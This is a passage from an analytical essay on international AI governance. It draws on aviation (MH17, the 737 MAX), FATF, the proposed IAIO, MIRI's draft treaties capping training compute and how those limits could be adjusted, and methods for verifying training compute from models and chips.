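The written decision followed on 30 June. It ordered the three countries to begin good-faith negotiations on full reparation, as the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the OSCE reported in *1528th Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2025). Australia said it was ready to take part, according to Dougherty (2025) in *Russia ordered to pay reparations for MH17 attack*. Despite the article's title, the Council ordered negotiations and did not fix a sum.

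Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, its main argument is that the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict, so the Council had no jurisdiction. Russia also disputes the evidence, the standard of proof and the finding that the missile launch was attributable to it. The jurisdictional argument rests on Article 89, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in war and gives the same freedom to any state that declares a national emergency and notifies the Council.

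The Council had read Article 89 more narrowly, as protecting military operations that comply with the law of war. In *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, Pezzano (2026) argues that a state that starts a war of aggression cannot use the exception at all, because it would benefit from its own wrong. He concedes that this would be hard to apply to MH17, since no authoritative body has found that Russia was committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014. An AI agreement would probably also need an exception for war or emergencies, and the MH17 case shows that a state may try to interpret such an exception very broadly.

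Russia filed its written case on 29 June 2026, according to TASS (*ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*). A Russian foreign ministry official told РИА Новости that Australia and the Netherlands would then reply, and that the hearings after that are usually long (*Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17*, 2026). The ministry has said it will not recognise the Council's decision. In September 2026 five governments, including those of the Netherlands and Australia, again called for full cooperation (Government of the Netherlands, *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States*, 2026). Russia was still pursuing its appeal in November, according to ПРАЙМ (*Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, 2026). Under Article 86, an appeal suspends a Council decision of this type, so Russia has no immediate obligation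 to negotiate.

TASS also quotes the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, who complained that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges. She has an obvious interest in discrediting the ruling, but her description of the Council is correct. States have used the procedure in other, equally political disputes. Russia has brought an Article 84 case against 37 states that closed their airspace to it and imposed aviation sanctions after it invaded Ukraine. *Moscow’s Diplomatic Moves in Montreal*, an analysis in the journal *Air and Space Law*, describes that case as a likely attempt to win concessions on the sanctions. Iran, which shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, appealed to the ICJ in April 2025 against a preliminary ruling in a case that Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom had brought against it (ICJ, 2025).

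Foreign regulators can act on a bad ICAO audit result without waiting for a court, so the audits have more influence than The Moscow Times (2025) suggested when it described ICAO as having "moral suasion" but no regulatory power. That description is fair for the MH17 case, where the main penalty for defying a final decision would be for ICAO's Assembly, in which all members sit, to suspend Russia's voting rights.

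### The Boeing 737 MAX

Mutual recognition depends on the home regulator being right. In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, under a long-standing system of delegation. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Other authorities relied heavily on the FAA's assessment and let the aircraft fly.

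On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered the software, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but left the aircraft in service. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157. China grounded the type the next day and Indonesia followed within hours, while the FAA told other regulators that it had no grounds to do the same. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU suspended flights, and the FAA again said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada acted on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested a link between the two crashes. The United States grounded the aircraft later that day.

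An ICAO audit would probably not have exposed the problem. The United States had scored well, and the audits check whether a country has a competent certification system, not whether its engineers have understood a particular piece of software. A panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not been adequately aware of how MCAS worked. Foreign regulators were then less willing to rely on the FAA's judgment. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but the EU did so only in January 2021, after its own review, and Chinese airlines did not resume flying it until January 2023.

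In defence of the aviation model, every other country had kept the right to close its own airspace, and within three days of the second 737 MAX crash, enough had done so to isolate the FAA, which was wrongly letting the plane fly. This worked because an aircraft has to enter a country's airspace to be useful there. A training run stays in its data centre, so a foreign regulator that distrusts the American or Chinese one could refuse the finished model but could not stop the training or the developer's internal deployment. The right to refuse access is therefore a good safeguard against a bad decision about deployment but a poor one against a bad decision about training.

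### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". It would cover civilian AI, which they define as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. The IAIO would write minimum standards with national regulators, then assess whether each country had put them into law and could reliably enforce them.

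The standards could require every country to license the development and deployment of models above a threshold (the proposal suggests 10²⁴ FLOP), the companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A model's developer would tell its national regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware, and would evaluate the risks itself or have an outside evaluator do so. The regulator could check that the training run had taken place on the declared hardware, and would also control access to the deployed model. A company's licence would depend on its security and past compliance. Data centres would have to account for the chips they bought, report customers who were training frontier models, and turn away any without a licence.

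The two numbers are fairly consistent. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take about 29 days to reach the threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unlicensed data centre could reach it only slowly. The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model described earlier would use 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 36 times the threshold. Under the proposal, the IAIO is expected to adjust the figure as algorithms improve. The proposal includes no cap on training, but a cap could become one of the standards, in which case each national regulator would refuse licences for runs above it.

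Participating countries would enforce the standards through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs there. Trager and colleagues suggest that these restrictions could be a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified jurisdiction would risk losing its own certificate. In their shorter account, the import ban is one of the standards from the start (Trager, Kreps and Harack, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*).

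Punishing a violator is a burden that each government would prefer to leave to the others. The condition is meant to solve this problem by making punishment the default. If domestic law already requires the trade ban, governments would have to act together to stop it. The proposers acknowledge that if one important market left, others might follow, and the strong version of the agreement could shrink to the weak version or collapse.

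They cite civil aviation's safety record as evidence that such systems succeed. There were 41 accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. ICAO deserves credit for only part of this impressive record, because engines, navigation and pilot training all improved enormously over the period and the audits began only in 1999. A British aviation safety official they interviewed attributed much of the direct effect on safety to national authorities, regional bodies and industry working together.

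### The Financial Action Task Force

The IAIO also borrows from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up without a treaty in 1989 to fight money laundering. Experts from other countries evaluate each country's laws against 40 recommendations and judge whether its system achieves 11 practical outcomes. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", which in 2025 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Banks examine transactions with countries on either list more closely or avoid them, and governments may order further restrictions on black-listed countries.

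Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is good evidence that lists can change national laws, but it doesn't show whether the new laws have reduced money laundering. Similarly, a country could pass an excellent AI statute but give its regulator too few staff to enforce it. FATF uses outcome tests to try to detect such cases, and the IAIO would probably include something similar.

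### Inspecting the regulator without seeing the secrets

Under this design, no company answers to the international body unless its government arranges it, so international and national rules still address different parties, at least formally. But the international body would be inspecting domestic regulation, because it cannot certify a regulator without judging how that regulator supervises companies. The IAIO's standards would be "requirements for the specific behaviors of domestic AI regulation agencies". They would cover licences, staff, penalties and access to deployed models, and could extend to algorithmic bias.

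Trager and colleagues accept this mainly because they consider the alternatives worse. Purely national regulation invites a "race to the bottom", in which countries weaken their rules to keep up with competitors. International inspectors inside the leading companies would probably learn how to build the most advanced models, and some might take that knowledge home. A national regulator can act as a "firewall" that examines the company closely and passes on only what the IAIO needs. It can also respond to a violation quickly, whereas referral to the UN Security Council is slow and political. Governments could also choose their own legal methods of meeting the standards, which leaves them more sovereignty than direct international licensing would.

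Some sensitive information would cross the firewall even if everyone followed the rules. Suppose an American developer finds a method that makes training ten times as efficient. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP should then fall to about 10²⁵, but if the United States explained why, it would reveal to its rivals that the method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could restrict such information to a small circle of trusted staff and penalize disclosure, as the IAEA does with national intelligence. They also suggest that a state might recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, but admit that other governments may find this unpersuasive.

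The audit itself poses a harder problem. ICAO's auditors can open a regulator's files on an airline because the files contain few secrets that a rival country would want. To check whether the American regulator had properly assessed a new model, an IAIO auditor would need the test results, details of the training run and perhaps access to the model, all of which the firewall is supposed to withhold. An audit limited to the statute, the organisation chart and a list of completed assessments could easily have given the FAA a passing result in 2017. Auditors might be able to review old cases or anonymised files instead, but frontier AI has so few developers that anonymising the files would offer little protection.

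The IAIO would offer to monitor companies for smaller countries that could not afford an expert regulator, and the home state would still impose the penalties. This voluntary service would be useful, but it would create an imbalance similar to the NPT's, with international inspectors monitoring companies in weaker countries and only national regulators monitoring the companies that build the most powerful models.

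### Whether a major AI power could lose its certificate

Aviation and finance offer some precedent for punishing large countries. The FAA downgraded India to Category 2 in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015. In April 2022 the EU banned 21 Russian airlines because Russia had let them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates, and the FAA downgraded Russia the same month. But the EU and the United States had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines over the war, so these measures had little further effect on them. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not put it on the black list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. FATF evaluators rated the United States non-compliant in 2016 on identifying the real owners of companies, but FATF never put it on its grey list or its black list. No large market has downgraded the American or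 Chinese aviation authority as the FAA did India's.

The aviation model would be harder to apply to AI. Trager and colleagues observe that the five permanent members of the Security Council broadly agree on what they want from aviation and nuclear safeguards, but that their interests in AI diverge. To bring in the leading AI states, they suggest reserving board seats for them, as the IAEA's board does for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Reserved seats would make the United States and China more likely to join, but would also make the board less likely to vote against either of them.

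The size of the penalty is another obstacle. The import rule would require that any AI involved in developing a product was trained in a certified jurisdiction. If the United States lost its certificate, other countries would have to refuse American models. Read literally, the rule would also make them refuse their trading partners' cars, medicines and software if engineers had used those models to design them. Few governments would impose that loss on themselves. Chip controls would put little pressure on the United States, as with Belfield's chip agreement. Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips but relies on American military support.

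The threat of losing access to advanced chips is weaker for China, because the United States already restricts its access. Certification might work as a reward if it restored that access, but Trager and colleagues expect it to be necessary for exports, not sufficient, so China could pass an audit of its regulator and still get no chips.

A milder penalty would be more believable. Certified countries could follow the pattern of the FAA's Category 2 and keep using a decertified country's existing models, refusing only new ones. A developer that depended on foreign customers would then have a strong reason to want its government recertified. A developer that wanted its next model mainly for its own research would lose much less, and could train it anyway.

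## Setting a limit on training and changing it

Neither the IAEA nor ICAO runs anything like a cap on training compute. The most detailed draft of one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. There are two versions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, keeps most of that text but puts different governments in charge.

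### MIRI's thresholds

Both versions ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government must notify an international body in advance, submit the code and give supervised access to the data. The body can then monitor the run and order a pause. Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without oversight. A separate rule bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, mainly to stop developers from substantially upgrading models that predate the agreement. By MIRI's count, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People have downloaded many of these, so neither version is meant to prevent their use.

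The limits are low. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the ban would begin at less than a hundredth of that compute. MIRI chose 10²⁴ because it expected models trained with that much compute to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and it wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

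A numerical limit also needs definitions. For example, chips perform more operations per second in less precise number formats, so the drafts count either the total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. The definitions still leave some cases open. If a company post-trains an old model ten times, using 9 × 10²² FLOP each time, this could count as ten permitted runs or one forbidden run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Whoever sets the rule would have to decide, and would have to keep clarifying the rule because developers would soon find other borderline cases.

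### Who would hold the power

The two versions give this continuing power to different governments.

| | Annotated treaty | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China at first |
| Changes to thresholds | Majority vote | Either member can veto |
| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | May start if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can extend the period | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
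| Exemptions | Two-thirds vote of the council | Technical body decides; either council member can veto |
| Amendments to the treaty itself | Every party must accept | The council decides alone |

Under the annotated treaty, other governments could outvote the United States on how much compute American companies may use, which the US Senate would be unlikely to accept. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the United States and China a veto each, and they argue that an agreement with fewer decision-makers can adapt faster. But either country could then block a lower limit that its own companies disliked. Smaller countries would also have no vote on amendments, so a government that joined to stop training above 10²⁴ FLOP could later be bound by a very different treaty.

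### How fast a fixed limit drifts

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g every year, a run of C FLOP after t years achieves what a run of

C × gᵗ

achieves today. With g = 3, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would after three years be worth 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at today's efficiency. With g = 6, it would be worth 216 times as much, or about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first figure is still below the largest recent runs, while the second would put a perfectly legal model at roughly the current frontier.

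Estimates of g vary widely:

| Estimate | g per year | Worth of a 10²⁴ run after three years | Years until it is worth 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 8 × 10²⁴ to 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.6 to 2.6 |
| Scher and colleagues, from a 2024 study | 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 |
| MIRI, models of 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ to 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 to 1.1 |

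Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To estimate how much compute alone adds to capability, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since those in each family share a training recipe and differ in compute. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain a year from better algorithms, but the individual families gave about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Each family has only four models, so the estimate depends on how twelve models scale.

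The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fits a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023–2025 and includes gains from post-training. The threefold rate covers 2012–2023 and mostly leaves post-training out. Developers who tune their models to do well on benchmarks would inflate the newer figure. But that figure measures how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached, which may be the relevant rate under a cap, because larger models from before the agreement would still be in use and developers could train small models on their outputs.

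There are also reasons to expect slower progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with gains in small training runs, which at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only 20-fold. Those figures correspond to about 2.7-fold and 1.35-fold a year. At the compute levels of 2023, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which most language models now use. An annual rate therefore averages over long periods of little progress and sudden jumps. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an article by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on a literature review and some small-scale tests. It found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If that remains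 true, a cap on training would itself reduce g. The estimates in the table don't include this effect, because they all measure progress without a cap.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but that changing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. A treaty could lower its limit automatically each year, but nobody knows the right rate. If the limit fell threefold a year while the compute needed fell sixfold, then after three years the treaty would allow training runs equivalent to eight times the compute its drafters had intended.

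The lower threshold also allows more capable models over time. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in roughly a week. At g = 3, such a run would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today after 4.2 years, and it would be unsupervised. Scher and colleagues note that the largest chip cluster a country can safely leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. Starting from their threshold of 16 chips, it would be smaller than one chip after three years. A body that only adjusted the thresholds would eventually have to regulate ordinary computers.

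### Restricting research to slow the drift

To avoid this, both of MIRI's drafts try to hold g down by restricting research. The restrictions cover work that makes frontier training more efficient, spreads training over many sites, improves AI chips or develops alternatives to machine learning. The international body sorts this research into a controlled category, which governments must monitor, and a banned one. Nobody may fund, teach or publish banned research. Epoch AI suggests that much of the progress comes from better data, but the ban would still apply, because MIRI's definition of training methods includes selecting and generating data.

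Scher and colleagues also propose allowing only approved techniques in training runs above 10²² FLOP, so a new method would be illegal in those runs until the technical body approved it. They defend the restrictions partly on the grounds that training efficiency can jump suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the threefold annual rate. If another such advance came with little warning, a limit that had looked safe could quickly become too high.

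A limit on compute alone leaves algorithmic research open as a source of progress, so negotiators would have to choose between restricting research and repeatedly lowering the compute threshold. Restricting research would require an international body to judge which computer science is permissible, although the limit began as a single number. If the treaty leaves research free, the falling threshold would eventually bring even small computers under international control.

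### State consent, majority vote and emergency change

Governments could keep the most control by requiring every state to agree to each change to the limit. This works for a limit that rarely needs changing. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which MIRI's drafters cite as a precedent, capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974, but what developers can get from a given amount of training compute changes every year. The annotated treaty notes that the parties to the NPT have never amended it. An AI limit that was as hard to change might be obsolete within a few years.

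The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, offers an intermediate method. Its parties can "adjust" the schedule for reducing a chemical that the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries binds every party, even those that voted against the change. Adjustments usually take effect after six months. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1987 developed countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the late 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into an almost complete phase-out by 1996.

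In an AI agreement, a similar rule would let governments lower the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP by vote but require ratification before the body could regulate research or deployment. It could also require separate majorities of the countries with frontier developers and the countries without them. If only the United States and China were in the first group, however, each would have a veto, as in Scher and colleagues' proposal. Tightening the Montreal Protocol's limits was easier because companies found substitutes for CFCs, which made deeper cuts cheaper. Complying with a training cap would probably become more expensive as the forgone models became more valuable.

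Majority voting may also run into constitutional limits. In 2006 a US appeals court held that American courts could not enforce as law a later decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The court reasoned that if such decisions were law, Congress might have unconstitutionally delegated lawmaking to an international body. Congress could reduce the problem by having an American agency adopt each new threshold, but the agency might refuse.

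MIRI's third method is the fastest. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Ordinary progress is too slow to justify this power, since thirty days at g = 3 or g = 6 adds only about 9% or 16%. A sudden advance might justify it. A data centre with 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours, long before a six-month adjustment took effect.

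Under the annotated treaty, a majority of the council could make the emergency change permanent. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could let it lapse, and the country whose developer had made the discovery would have the strongest motive to do so. Neither draft prevents the Director-General from making the same change again on day 31. A carefully drafted treaty would, because the Director-General could otherwise make a temporary power permanent by repeating the change.

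### Exemptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles

MIRI does not want to block useful, specialised AI. Under the annotated treaty, ten of the fifteen council members could exempt activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations if the Director-General considered them safe. An exempt run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and smaller runs could be presumed approved. Exemptions matter because both drafts treat unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose.

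The council would therefore have to judge what a model is for. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on scans, patient records and medical journals. If the model also learns to write software and plan experiments, the council could tell little about its danger from its medical purpose, and would need to examine its training data and abilities. The council would also need some assurance that the hospitals would not later sell the model as a general assistant, and requiring this would restrict deployment.

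Medicine is a particularly difficult category because protein models that may help researchers design drugs could also help someone design a pathogen. One such model, ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The American executive order of 2023 therefore applied a stricter threshold to models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. MIRI's medical exemption could instead loosen the limit for ESM3.

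The parties to the Montreal Protocol have had to make comparable judgements. They allowed continued production of CFCs for asthma inhalers until manufacturers had alternatives, and for years they considered requests to use methyl bromide on crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. They did this without taking over health or farm policy. But they could measure the chemical requested and check whether a substitute existed, while a council deciding on a medical AI would have to predict what the model might learn.

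An exemption could instead depend on technical features. For example, a driving model could qualify if it was trained only on road data, with no general text or code. Inspectors could check this without deciding whether self-driving cars are socially useful. Such an exemption would exclude many valuable medical systems, because doctors want models that can read and write.

### The case for a narrow mandate

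The strongest political reason for giving the body a narrow mandate is that governments could accept one without settling their other disagreements about AI. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled superintelligence, but they will not agree on censorship or privacy. A government is also more likely to let an outside body set a numerical limit on training than let it set the country's health or research policy.

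Freedom of speech is a further reason, at least in the United States, because a ban on publishing AI research restricts what people may write, while a cap restricts the use of machines. The annotated treaty cites *United States v. The Progressive*, a 1979 case in which the American government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy rules are constitutional. Restrictions on AI research would cover far more people and might well raise the question again.

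Many people also fear the power of the international body. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse centralised chips, supervised training and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the current course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, and they suggest limiting the body's authority, sharing control among countries and making its work transparent. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its owners could control it, but someone who doubts either assumption may see only the new surveillance. The agreement would also have no end date, and a departing country would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Because leaving would be so hard, governments have good reason to define the body's powers tightly before they join.

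In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Judit Bayer, an associate professor at the Hungarian university BGE, calls on the EU to start an organisation that deals only with global catastrophes from AI. It would leave out privacy, bias and market regulation because countries cannot agree on them. States, companies, researchers and civil society would share control, and states could veto the organisation's founding standards but not its technical enforcement.

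Bayer's organisation would act mainly through APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. It would license the APIs of high-risk models and could revoke access or publish the names of violators. Its mandate would cover a narrow set of harms, but it would work by controlling deployment, and a licence for a whole API would affect harmless uses too. Bayer recognises that closed systems and unregistered APIs could escape the scheme. A developer that used a dangerous model only for its own research would not need a public API, so the scheme would complement a cap on training rather than replace one.

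### Whether a narrow mandate would be enough, or would last

A body that regulates only training can work only if it acts early enough. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments must control its use as well as further training. In August 2025, MIRI's drafters thought that the models available then did not obviously need such controls. The longer governments wait, the less a training limit alone can do, and setting a lower limit would not make up for the delay because it would not affect models that already exist.

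Even an early limit would put pressure on the body to expand its remit. If algorithms improved, it would seek power over research. If it granted a medical exemption, it would ask how hospitals used the model. The annotated treaty considers an alternative in which governments centralise only the functions that must be central and arrange verification and enforcement among themselves. But those functions still include maintaining limits on research, development and deployment, so the body could leave enforcement to governments and still have very broad authority to make rules.

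Bayer says she expects the organisation to grow, perhaps by adding branches for ethics, human rights or data governance. That could weaken her main argument, as a government that refused to join an organisation dealing with human rights might also refuse to join one that planned to. The Montreal Protocol also expanded in 2016, when its parties agreed to reduce HFCs, which do little damage to the ozone layer but warm the climate. But they did this through the Kigali Amendment, which each country could choose whether to ratify.

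MIRI's drafts would allow the restrictions to grow without that choice. The technical body can change definitions and methods, including the definition of restricted research, with the council's approval or subject to its veto. Only a "fundamental" revision of an article's purpose needs an amendment. For example, the body could reclassify work on running existing models more cheaply as banned research and call this a clarification, while a cloud company would regard it as a new policy. The annotated treaty concedes that overzealous officials might impose pointless restrictions, and it suggests that the procedure for changing a definition could vary by definition.

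### Closed lists, expiry dates and appeals

A treaty could give the body a closed list of powers: setting the training thresholds, deciding how to count FLOP and ruling on violations. Countries would keep all other powers, and any addition to the list would need ratification. This would probably prevent gradual expansion of the body's powers better than a general promise to respect sovereignty. A closed list of dangerous techniques would be much less useful because developers would soon find one that was not on it.

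The Chemical Weapons Convention shows the weakness of such lists. Its parties added the Novichok nerve agents to its schedules only in November 2019, more than a year after the poisoning in Salisbury, England, although specialists had known of these agents since the 1990s. The convention also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, but an AI treaty could not rely on a similar rule because a developer can build a dangerous model with good intentions. The convention's cap on exemptions is a more helpful precedent. A country may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. An AI treaty could similarly cap the total compute each country uses for exempt training, which would limit the harm from a mistaken exemption.

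Expiry dates suit exemptions and emergency powers. If a medical exemption ended after two years, the council would have to review it with better knowledge of the model. Putting an expiry date on the main limit would be dangerous, because a government that wanted to resume the race could refuse to renew it. It would be safer to let the limit continue and put an expiry date on the body's more intrusive powers, such as its control of research. Under a consensus rule, though, either the United States or China could then end the research ban by refusing to renew it, and the drift would resume.

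A right of appeal would protect companies and researchers only if they could use it themselves. In the annotated treaty, a government can appeal against excessive delay in approving a training run, but a developer cannot. Bayer would give all stakeholders a right of appeal. There is some evidence that outside courts can force an international body to provide a way to appeal. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN sanctions list, partly because he had had no fair chance to challenge it. The next year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from that list.

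An appeal against a training limit should not suspend the limit in the way that an appeal to the ICJ suspends the ICAO Council's ruling on MH17. A developer that could train above the limit while its case was pending might finish training within days, and the outcome of the appeal would then make little difference. The treaty could keep the limit in force during the appeal and require compensation for a developer that won.

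## Monitoring training compute

Before anyone can rule on an appeal or an alleged violation, they need to know how many operations a training run took. Inspectors could calculate this from the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, but the developer would have to reveal both. They could also count operations from the chips, which reveals much less about the model but doesn't show what the computing was for.

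### Counting from the model and from the chips

Inspectors can estimate a model's training compute with the rule of thumb 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, N is the total. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these N should include only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who counted all 671 billion parameters would get a figure about 18 times the correct one.

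The count from the hardware is

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's maximum FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. It is usually well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) identifies memory and the connections between chips as the bottlenecks. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 990 × 10¹² FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about twice that in the less precise 8-bit format.

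| H100 chips | Training run | Time at 16-bit, 40% utilisation | Time at 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 days |
| 16 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 days | 1.2 days |
| 10,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 292 days | 117 days |

Ten thousand chips could therefore exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, while 16 chips would need years. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips as the threshold for unmonitored clusters. The American executive order of 2023 set a far higher threshold for clusters, at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. That was reasonable for monitoring runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, which such a cluster would complete in about a month, but it would be useless for enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same cluster could reach in seven hours.

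Inspectors learn most by comparing the count from the chips with the count from the model. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower connections. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The count from the model is 33% of that, which is a plausible utilisation, although DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic. A utilisation of 3% or 130% would have meant that at least one of the declared figures was wrong.

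### From the chip factory to the data centre

Both counts depend on declarations, and a government will want evidence that its rival's declarations are complete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the technical readiness of 20 ways to monitor chips, verify claims about their use, or enforce limits on their use. The table uses those ratings where they apply.

| Evidence | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 | Who could collect it |
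|---|---|---|---|
| Production records | How many advanced chips exist | Trade data usable now; full production controls near-term | Producing countries, with international inspectors in factories |
| Chip register | Who holds each chip | Near-term | National regulators, with a copy for the international body |
| Declared data centres | Where large clusters are and how much power they use | Usable now for rough checks | National regulators |
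| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now | International inspectors, or national ones under spot checks |
| Evidence of chip use | Whether the chips trained a model | Cloud records usable now; secure meters need research | Mostly national regulators, until confidential methods work |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Undeclared chips and runs | Intelligence in use; protection for whistleblowers patchy | National agencies, with an international office for tips |

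Production is the easiest stage to monitor because few companies are involved. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer in 2023. The most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Many of the factories are in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and might be unable to join an AI treaty. The IAEA has worked around the same problem by inspecting nuclear plants in Taiwan under an arrangement that includes the United States.

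A register would identify each chip and record its sale, movement and destruction. National regulators could check these records against the chips they find, much as nuclear operators account for their material, but with less tolerance for losses. If a country had registered 500,000 H100s and inspectors found 499,000, the missing 0.2% could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. The register would also have to include chips sold before it existed. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police to look for these using sales records, mandatory reports and data on power use.

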